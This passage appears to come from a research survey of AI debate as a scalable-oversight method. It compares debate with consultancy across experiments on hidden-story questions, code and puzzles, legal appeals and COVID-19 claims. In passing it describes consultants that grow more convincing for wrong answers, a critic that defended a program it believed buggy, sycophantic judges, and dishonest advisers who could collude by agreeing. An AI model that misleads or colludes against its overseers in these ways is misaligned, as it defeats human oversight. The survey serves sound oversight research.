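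$$\bar\omega_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. This calculation does not require knowing which answers are right, so developers could use it on questions that nobody can answer.

To make a model more persuasive, the researchers mostly used *best-of-N sampling*. The model wrote up to 32 versions of a speech, and another model that had not read the story chose the one most likely to convince a judge. They also had models revise their speeches after criticism, but this helped less.

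They then gave each debater two ratings, one for debates in which it defended the right answer and one for debates in which it defended the wrong one. The difference between the two, in Elo points, is the truth advantage. It was larger for more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were also more accurate if the model was more persuasive. By the formula above, judge accuracy of 76% in such debates corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points.

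In the main comparison, the experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and each speech was the best of 16 candidates. Debates had three rounds and the same total word limit as consultancies. A tool marked quotations that matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those.

| Help given to the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

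The figure for humans judging without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two. The ranking is the same for both kinds of judge, which suggests that a judge need not be a transformer to benefit from debate. The human judges also knew fairly well which of their verdicts to doubt. Discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

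As Khan and colleagues selected more convincing speeches from consultants, the judge's accuracy fell, whereas it rose with more persuasive debaters. The consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

Best-of-N sampling does not seem to explain why Khan and colleagues' result differs from Michael and colleagues' result with GPT-4. In one of Khan and colleagues' preliminary experiments, human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the experts were GPT-4 models without such sampling. The two projects used different prompts, questions, debate rules and judges, any of which might explain the discrepancy. Architecture is an unlikely explanation, since both projects used versions of GPT-4.

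A debater's persuasiveness also depends on the judge, since people and language models evidently differ in what persuades them. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 and one on GPT-3.5, with human judges. Model judges had rated the two 139 points apart, but human judges were about equally accurate with both.

### A simple model of a verdict

A small mathematical model helps to explain why persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants have different effects. It is only an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Let $s_T$ be the skill of the debater defending the true answer, $s_F$ the skill of the debater defending the false one, $a$ the truth advantage, and $k$ the judge's persuadability. The chance of a correct verdict is

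$$P = \sigma\big(k\,(s_T - s_F + a)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. With a truth advantage of 0.5, the chances are as follows.

| Skill of the two sides | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| False side better by 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

When truth gives a debater an advantage, a more persuadable judge is more accurate if the debaters are equally skilled but less accurate if the liar is much more skilled, because persuadability amplifies the overall advantage of either side. If the debaters are equally skilled and truth gives no advantage, the judge is right half the time whatever the value of $k$.

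When one model plays both sides, $s_T$ and $s_F$ are equal and cancel out. Making the model more persuasive then changes the judge's accuracy only if it also changes the truth advantage. This fits both of the earlier results. Radhakrishnan found that accuracy depended on the difference in skill between the debaters but not clearly on their overall skill, as expected if the truth advantage is constant. Khan and colleagues found that both the truth advantage and accuracy grew with skill.

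A consultant has no opponent whose skill could cancel its own. Let $u$ be the consultant's skill minus the judge's resistance to a lone advocate, and suppose that being right adds $a/2$ to the consultant's case and being wrong subtracts $a/2$. The judge is correct when it accepts a true answer or rejects a false one, so its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\big(k(u + \tfrac{a}{2})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(k(u - \tfrac{a}{2})\big)\Big].$$

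With $k = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, the judge's accuracy is 56% when $u$ is 0. When $u$ is 3, the judge accepts 96% of true answers but also 94% of false ones, and its accuracy falls to 51%. In a debate with the same $k$ and $a$, accuracy stays at 62% however skilled the two sides are.

The formula also predicts that consultants' skill matters little while the judge is still sceptical. Raising the consultant's win rate from 36% to 50% changes accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Accuracy falls noticeably once the judge starts to believe nearly everything.

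### Hearing both sides without a reply

The cancellation requires only that the judge compare two equally skilled advocates, who need not answer each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested how much the replies add. They trained a small Llama 3 model to win two-round debates about QuALITY stories, and trained another copy as a consultant. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts to make it better calibrated and less inclined to agree with a lone consultant.

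They compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. In *single* consultancy, the judge hears one side. In *ensembled* consultancy, it hears each side separately and the researchers average its verdicts. In *double* consultancy, it reads both sides together, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
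| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the 9-point difference between single consultancy and debate comes from the judge hearing both sides. The debaters' replies account for at most 2 points, and even that might be due to differences in how debaters and consultants were trained. Judges were about as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts, although Irving and colleagues had expected it to be central to debate.

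It is less clear whether an opponent matters more as models improve. In the same researchers' preliminary experiments with one-round debates, the judge's accuracy rose with the advocates' skill by almost the same amount in debate and in double consultancy. In the later experiment, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training the consultants had no clear effect on accuracy in any kind of consultancy.

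The result for single consultancy differs from the decline that Khan and colleagues observed, but the illustrative model is consistent with both. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was sceptical, and training raised the consultant's win rate only from 36% to 50%, whereas Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If this explanation is right, the two projects differ in how their judges were trained to respond to a lone advocate, and the same transformer could behave either way.

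### Beyond hidden stories

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results apply to other tasks. They used nine sets of questions, including three in which only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judges and debaters had the same information. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

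Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a stronger baseline, and debate beat it reliably only when the article was hidden. Even then, Gemma 7B did not benefit, and every judge did better if it could read the article. On text questions without a hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

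Greater debater skill also helped the judge less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Every debater had a truth advantage, but it grew only slightly with skill on the hidden-article tasks and showed no clear trend on the other text tasks. Choosing the best of four speeches seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. The illustrative model gives this result when both sides gain the same amount of skill and the truth advantage stays the same.

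Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as an AI system usually would in practice. Judges found a consultant about equally convincing whether it chose the right or the wrong answer. Adding an opponent helped judges notice wrong choices much more often, but also led them to reject more right ones. On hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall with a consultant alone, presumably because a strong model with the article usually chose correctly. If the consultant is right 95% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be 95% accurate but will never catch its mistakes.

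Experiments in 2025 and 2026 changed other parts of the set-up. Michael and colleagues had warned that their judges started with no strong opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 on factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

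Adversarial debate may be harmful when the judge is too weak to follow it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. In the comparison that varied the judge, collaboration beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones. This is consistent with Gemma 7B's failure to benefit from debate, and with Khan and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 judged less accurately as debates grew longer.

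### Truth, belief and honesty training

The truth advantage might come from the debater believing its answer rather than from the answer being true. A debater that has read the story usually knows the right answer, so on QuALITY its beliefs nearly always match the facts. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied belief by itself, using 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion that have no agreed answer. They asked four language models for their views several times, in different words, and kept only questions on which each model was consistent.

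All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. If this also holds for factual questions, a debater's sincere belief in a wrong answer could offset some or all of its opponent's advantage from defending the truth, or even outweigh it. Two debaters trained on the same data might share the mistake, and the one assigned the right answer would then have to argue against its own belief.

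The judge's own opinions are another possible explanation. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge's verdicts on a given question agreed with each other 84.5% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when defending what they believed, even if they argued no better. A second model that compared individual arguments in fact rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Since the questions have no right answers, the experiment can't show whether the verdicts were accurate.

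The truth advantage may also come from training. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' and Kenton and colleagues' experiments had all been fine-tuned to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that their models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. A model trained to deceive might argue for falsehoods much better, which would shrink the truth advantage even if the architecture and the story stayed the same.

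### Information and persuasion

In hidden-text experiments, it is hard to separate the effect of argument from the effect of information. A judge who hasn't read a story will usually answer better after seeing relevant passages from it, whether or not anyone argues well. Khan and colleagues tested this by removing either the arguments or the quotations. Accuracy fell without quotations because the dishonest side could invent its own version of the story. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

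This agrees with the earliest experiment, in which people also did best with quotations and no arguments. It also suggests that much apparent debating skill may be skill at finding passages, which could explain why training helped Arnesen and colleagues' debaters. The fully trained model quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before it learned to win.

The adversarial set-up may still be useful, because each side has a reason to reveal passages that the other would leave out. That would make debate a good way to search a long document, but it would not show that debate helps a judge follow a difficult proof, where everyone can see all the steps and the judge struggles to understand them. Kenton and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, and Carro and colleagues repeated it in their 2026 comparison of human and AI judges.

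In the illustrative model, accuracy alone can't settle the question because it depends only on the product $ka$ when the debaters are equally skilled. A judge with $k = 2$ and $a = 0.5$ and a judge with $k = 1$ and $a = 1$ are both right 73% of the time. The first responds strongly to small differences between arguments, while the second responds weakly but has much better evidence for the true side. If the false side's skill rose by 1, the first judge's accuracy would fall to 27% and the second's only to 50%.

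Tournaments between unequal debaters provide more information, but Elo ratings don't separate the judge's persuadability from the debaters' skill, because doubling $k$ while halving every skill and the truth advantage leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparing several judges on the same debates helps because it holds the speeches fixed. Khan and colleagues made this comparison and found that GPT-4-Turbo, their most accurate judge, also produced the widest spread of ratings, which corresponds to a larger $k$ in the model. Separate experiments have measured more directly how easily judges are swayed.

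For a new architecture, the quantities to measure are therefore the difference in the debaters' skill, the judge's persuadability, and the truth advantage with and without hidden evidence. Architecture could affect any of these. For example, a state-space judge might fail to retain the exact words of a quotation. None of these experiments used a language-model judge known to have a different architecture, so the size of such effects is unknown. Experiments such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) let the judge see the whole problem, to test whether argument helps when there is no hidden text to reveal.

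## Critics and judges on problems the judge can see

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The judge could see the whole problem, so an argument could help only by making the answer easier to check.

### How the experiment worked

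A strong model, the proposer, answers a problem. A critic, which is the same model in another role, reads the answer and states whether it agrees. Both then give two speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. Neither is assigned a side to defend, and the critic is instructed to agree with right answers. The baseline, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic, is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy.

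The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is right, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If a judge approves $r$ right answers, rejects $w$ wrong ones and makes $e$ mistakes, its score is

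$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2r}{2r+e} + \frac{2w}{2w+e}\right).$$

If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves all of them is 75% accurate but scores 0.43. In the table, a solve rate is the share of problems a model solves alone, and a one-point gain is an increase of 0.01 in the score.

| Debaters (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Programming | +14.0 |
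| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points. In the three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong answers. With the Gemini models, for example, the share of all verdicts that approved a wrong answer fell from 18.3% to 8.3%. These mistakes are harmful if the verdicts serve as rewards, because they reinforce the model's errors.

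Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not help judges as the critic did. It made no significant difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 5.6 points.

The results improved on Elasky and Nakasako's earlier experiments, in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Faulty test questions were part of the reason. On one programming benchmark, judges had seemed to approve 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. A later audit found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, including tests that failed correct programs.

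### The critic's edge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. They call this combination a *usable advantage*. In the next table, the critic's edge is its score minus the judge's score when the judge sees only the problem and the answer. The approximate edges are calculated from the paper's error rates. The checking rate is the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some verification of its own, such as tracing a program on an example.

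| Debaters and judge | Critic's edge | Gain from its opening | Checking without a critic | Checking with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +20 | +18.5 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | +16 | +17.7 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | +12 | +14.0 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +1 | +2.3 | 61–67% | 25–53% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | −6 | −1.6 | 67–82% | 16–31% |

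In most rows, the judge's gain from the opening statement is close to the critic's initial lead over the judge. In the successful pairings, debate raised the judge's score to within about 3 points of the critic's.

The researchers also gave the saved Qwen3.5-122B debates to a stronger judge and tried a simpler judge prompt that left out the instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example before deciding.

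| Judge | Gain with original prompt | Gain with simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +3.3 | +1.9 |

The score after a debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four cases. The gain shrank because the judge's score without a critic, in consultancy, rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.82. This is the study's best evidence that the edge matters, since the debates were the same and only the judge or its instructions changed. It also means that about half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the judge worse on its own. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that judge more often returned its verdict in an unreadable format.

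### Why the generation-verification gap was not enough

Every critic judged answers better than it produced them, including the critics that didn't help. For instance, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming problems and classified 80% of the proposed answers correctly, a gap of 12 points, but its judge, gpt-oss-20B, classified 83% correctly without a critic. Qwen3.5-122B had a gap of 16 points, not much larger, but it classified 89% correctly, compared with 78% for its judge alone.

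The generation-verification gap compares how well a model verifies answers with how well the same model generates them. A judge benefits from a critic that is better than the judge, so a positive gap doesn't show that debate will help. The size of the gap might still be informative, because the paper's figures imply gaps of 16 to 28 points in the successful pairings and 11 to 12 in the others. Elasky and colleagues describe the gap as necessary but not sufficient. Their experiment can't show that it is necessary, because every pairing had a positive gap.

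### Does the judge have to check?

It is less clear that checking caused the difference between the pairings. A judge that repeated an honest critic's answers without checking them would also gain 20 points if the critic had a 20-point edge. Even a careful judge learns little from a critic with no edge, unless the critic catches mistakes the judge misses. Checking is most valuable when the critic might be dishonest, and no critic in this experiment was instructed or trained to deceive.

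The published transcripts also do not fully fit the explanation. One successful debate was about a program that had to build a tree with $n$ points whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. With three points, the smallest possible total is $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$, but the program also accepted totals of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the Qwen judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After the debate, it tried $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, got a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

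Elasky and colleagues credit the critic in their summary with the argument that exposed this error, but in the full transcript the critic endorsed the program. In its written reasoning, the critic worked out the correct minimum and noticed the likely bug, then decided to defend the program because its instructions did not let it change position. The judge may have found the bug independently or, if it could read the critic's reasoning, got the idea from there.

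The Claude critic also endorsed a wrong answer in the successful puzzle transcript. It questioned why the proposed grid contained a second copy of the input, but then dropped the objection. The judge took up the point, concluded that each worked example contained the input only once, and rejected the answer. A critic can evidently help by raising a doubt even when its own conclusion is wrong.

The unsuccessful transcript, from the gpt-oss pairing, is about a walker on an infinite grid who moves one step up, down, left or right at a time. The task is to find the smallest number of points to block so that the walker can't get from within distance $n$ of the centre to anywhere farther out. The proposer's program rounds $n$ up to a power of two and multiplies by four. For $n = 4$ it prints 16, but a short calculation shows the right answer is 20.

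The critic was right to reject the program but gave a false reason, claiming that the program simply multiplied $n$ by four. The judge compared this claim with the code, correctly dismissed it, and then approved the program with 99% confidence without testing whether the proposer's formula was right. According to the paper's summary, the judge invented a special rule for $n = 0$, but the program in the full transcript contains that rule. Since the judge did check the critic's claim, a true objection might have changed its verdict.

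These discrepancies are a reason for caution about the checking rates, which come from the same automated review as the summaries. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts using a questionnaire, and the researchers had not yet compared its labels with human ones. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of a fall as large as gpt-oss-20B's, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Cooperation instead of debate

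If a judge is too weak to assess competing arguments, the models advising it could try to settle the disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. In each of up to five turns, the models looked for the premise or step they disagreed on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then read the discussion.

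Averaged over two pairs of advisers and two weak judges, accuracy was 62.1% with cooperation and 49.2% with debate, which is about what a judge would get by guessing between the two answers. Cooperation's advantage disappeared with stronger judges, though the researchers tested this with only one pair of advisers.

The judge contributed little to the success of cooperation. The advisers agreed at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Always choosing the generally stronger adviser's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than cooperation, though a supervisor might not know which adviser was stronger.

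A judge that nearly always accepts a consensus offers almost no protection when both advisers are wrong. The researchers assume that the advisers are broadly honest and argue that dishonest ones would undermine debate and cooperation alike. But if one adviser is honest, debate at least gives the judge an objection to consider, while two dishonest advisers could agree with each other. Cooperation therefore looks better suited to using experts who are already trusted than to testing whether they are trustworthy.

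### General ability and architecture

Elasky and colleagues describe the critic's edge and the judge's checking as "capability properties", though more specific ones than the share of problems a model solves. Both were present in the three successful pairings and absent in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one is missing. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the result as a minimum level of capability that the judge must reach, which fits the five pairings equally well.

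The two explanations differ on how much debate should help a capable judge with an equally capable critic. It should still help a lot if general ability matters, but only a little if the critic's advantage over the judge matters. The result with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge favours the second explanation, because the gain fell to 3.3 points with the stronger judge. Checking could be tested similarly by giving gpt-oss-20B a much better critic and measuring whether gpt-oss-20B's verdicts improve.

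The models differed in architecture, although the researchers didn't choose any pairing for that reason. According to Qwen, three of every four layers in Qwen3.5-35B use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that, like Mamba, keeps a fixed-size memory. The remaining layers use full attention. vLLM's guide to running the larger model, *Qwen3.5 122B A10B*, describes the same kind of design. Qwen3-4B and both gpt-oss models use ordinary attention throughout. Google and Anthropic have not published their models' designs.

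Debate can therefore help a judge that isn't an ordinary transformer. The hybrid design doesn't guarantee success, because Qwen3.5-35B gained from debate as a judge but failed to help Qwen3-4B as a critic. The two failures don't show that ordinary attention was the cause either, since those judges were smaller than Qwen3.5-35B and had critics with little or no advantage. Debate's success varied with the capability profile in this study, but the study can't rule out a separate effect of architecture.

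A more direct test could reuse the saved debates, as the researchers did when they changed the Qwen judge. A state-space judge and a transformer judge with the same unaided score would read the same speeches, and any difference in their gains would be evidence that something other than the critic's edge mattered. The test would not have to cost much, since Elasky and colleagues estimate that running all 976 Qwen3.5-122B programming debates, including the speeches, cost about $58.

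### A check before deployment

Elasky and colleagues propose that developers test a critic and judge on a small sample of problems with known answers before relying on debate. The developers would measure how well each classifies answers alone and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If the critic classifies answers no better than the judge, developers should not expect more speeches to help.

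Developers could run this check on an architecture they know nothing about, because it requires only the models' outputs and the right answers to compare them with. Right answers are scarce on the problems where people most need help with oversight, so developers would have to test on easier problems and assume that the critic's advantage persists on harder ones. They would also have to assume that the critic is as honest when deployed as it is in the test.

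The check has not yet been shown to predict which pairings will gain from debate, because the researchers identified its two conditions from the same five pairings it explains. A fair test would measure the edge and the checking rate for new pairings and predict which will gain before running the debates.

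## How easily human and AI judges are swayed

Developers can measure how easily advocates sway a judge by changing the advocates and keeping the case the same. The developers don't need to know the right answer to do this. Suttle and Lillis used this method with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so competent lawyers evidently disagreed about the answer.

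Four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers then repeatedly drew a case and two opposing arguments by different models, and gave the same draws to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model at two reasoning settings. Each advocate's side was random, so the merits of the cases should roughly cancel out. An advocate that wins far more than half of its cases must therefore be influencing the judge.

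### Two measures of persuadability

Suppose two advocates meet $n$ times before the same judge and win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the cases. The judge's *pairwise persuadability* is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n},$$

which is how far the better advocate's win rate lies above 50%. If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 90 of 100 cases, $p_2$ is 0.4. *Population persuadability* combines all six pairings of the four advocates:

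$$p_{\text{pop}} = \frac{\sum |m_1 - m_2|}{2\,n_{\text{pop}}},$$

where $n_{\text{pop}}$ is the total number of cases.

Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and about 70% of the time (Suttle and Lillis report the top figure as 71%). In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. All these effects were statistically significant.

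The lowest scores are less impressive than they look. The formulas use absolute differences, so luck alone produces a score above zero. With about 100 cases per pairing, a judge that tossed a coin would have a population persuadability of about 0.04. The scores also depend on the advocates, and replacing GPT-4o, the weakest of the four, with a better one would probably lower every score with the same judges.

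### Judges that cannot tell arguments apart

A judge can get a low score because it forms its own view of the case, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and decides more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they asked the judge to decide without hearing any arguments, then gave it only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result.

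The table gives seven of the 20 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the two extra tests.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed by a lone advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more thinking | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 70% | 26% | 93% |
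| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 62% | 31% | 72% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano's low score in the first column is similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but it evidently comes from failing to compare the two arguments rather than from independence. Reversing their order changed its verdict more often than chance would, and a lone advocate nearly always persuaded it. Anyone choosing a debate judge by the first column alone might therefore pick the worst one in the table.

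The order in which the parties were presented affected the better judges too. Reversing it changed at least 11% of every judge's verdicts, usually far more than the judge's answers varied when it was given no arguments. Seven of the 20 judges had a statistically significant lean, two toward the party presented first and five toward the party presented second.

The table shows the version of the lone-advocate test in which the judge did not see its earlier decision. When the prompt included that decision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time instead of 11%, while GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort changed its verdict 6% of the time instead of 19%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. With two advocates, there is no single user position to agree with, which may be one reason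 to prefer debate to consultancy for such a judge.

### Better law or better rhetoric

A persuadable judge might be responding to the legal content of an argument or to how well the advocate writes. To separate these two effects, the researchers gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. If content matters, the summary should help advocates, especially the weaker ones.

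The summary helped a little. When the same model argued both sides and only one side had the summary, that side won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. GPT-4o gained more than GPT-5.1 did. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself, but it is unlikely that all eight would favor the summary by chance.

Judges were also usually more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones. Language models probably know more American law than Irish law, which would explain the difference if they need legal knowledge to recognise a good legal argument. But the difference was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons, and with only five cases from each country, it could be due to the particular cases used.

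Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side and agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The AI judges may be reacting to something these two readers didn't value, but the readers disagreed with each other too often to be a reliable standard.

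### How persuadable a judge should be

Courts hear both sides partly because it is fair and partly because a judge who has heard both is more likely to decide correctly. In debate training, the judge should also be persuadable because one that no argument can persuade gives the debaters the same reward whatever they say. But if the judge always sides with the better debater, its verdicts measure how well the debaters argue, not which side is right.

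Suttle and Lillis don't think there is a correct level of persuadability for hard legal questions, and they consider it a political question how much is too much. Persuadability is easier to assess on factual questions, because one can count how often a judge switches to the correct answer. As in the logistic model of a verdict, greater persuadability makes a judge more accurate only if the true side has the overall advantage.

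*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports how often a lone AI consultant swayed people. When the consultant argued for the truth to people who had started out wrong, they ended up right 75% of the time. When it argued for a falsehood to people who had started out right, it changed their minds 51% of the time. These people were very persuadable, and only moderately more so by the truth. A judge who was swayed 60% of the time by the truth and 10% of the time by falsehoods would be less persuadable but much more useful.

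### The same debates before people and models

Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between a true and a false statement before the debate and again after it. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, though Claude presumably knew more about the subjects than most of the human judges did.

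The table shows accuracy when the researchers did not assign the AI judges any beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss narrowly missed significance. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. It made Claude Sonnet 4 significantly worse.

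In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate removed about 28% of people's errors and 37% of GPT-5.2's, so by this measure GPT-5.2 benefited more. Despite the paper's title, the results don't show that people make better debate judges than transformers, because the starting accuracies are too different. People began below chance and had a lot of room to improve, while GPT-5.2 was initially wrong on only 15% of the questions.

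The 16-point gain among human judges is also less solid than it looks. The percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If they had all guessed again at random, about 46 would have been right, and 53 isn't clearly better than that. Adding the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group provides better evidence, with an overall accuracy of 61.3%. Their confidence was also informative, since 74% of judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right.

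People's low starting accuracy was partly by design. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic, and wrote the statements so that a false belief would point to the wrong answer. They tried to recreate this in the models by assigning them true or false beliefs in the prompt, which lowered their starting accuracy to 50–54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, and made little difference to the other three proprietary models. Assigning beliefs makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, but a model playing a role may keep to a false belief because it was instructed to.

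Carro and colleagues suggest that the models gained little because they had already learned most of these facts. That would explain small gains, but not why Gemma's accuracy fell from 72% to roughly chance after a debate in which one side was telling the truth. Like GPT-5-nano in the legal cases, Gemma may have abandoned its own answer without being able to tell which advocate was right.

### Judges who already have an opinion

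The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compares judges whose accuracies were more similar. Its 68 human judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite sources.

Debate helped people with mainstream and sceptical views about equally, but consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised the sceptics' from 59% to 64%. The mainstream group's drop came largely from people who had been right at first. They switched to the wrong answer in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates, so hearing an opponent seems to have protected them from persuasive false arguments.

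Debate also improved calibration, as measured by the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to a lone consultant, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

After debates on the same kind of claims, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, and people 70.1%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge as a person with a background and beliefs about COVID-19 copied from the human participants, its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%. Rewriting GPT-4o's prompt therefore changed accuracy by about 8 points, far more than replacing people with a transformer did.

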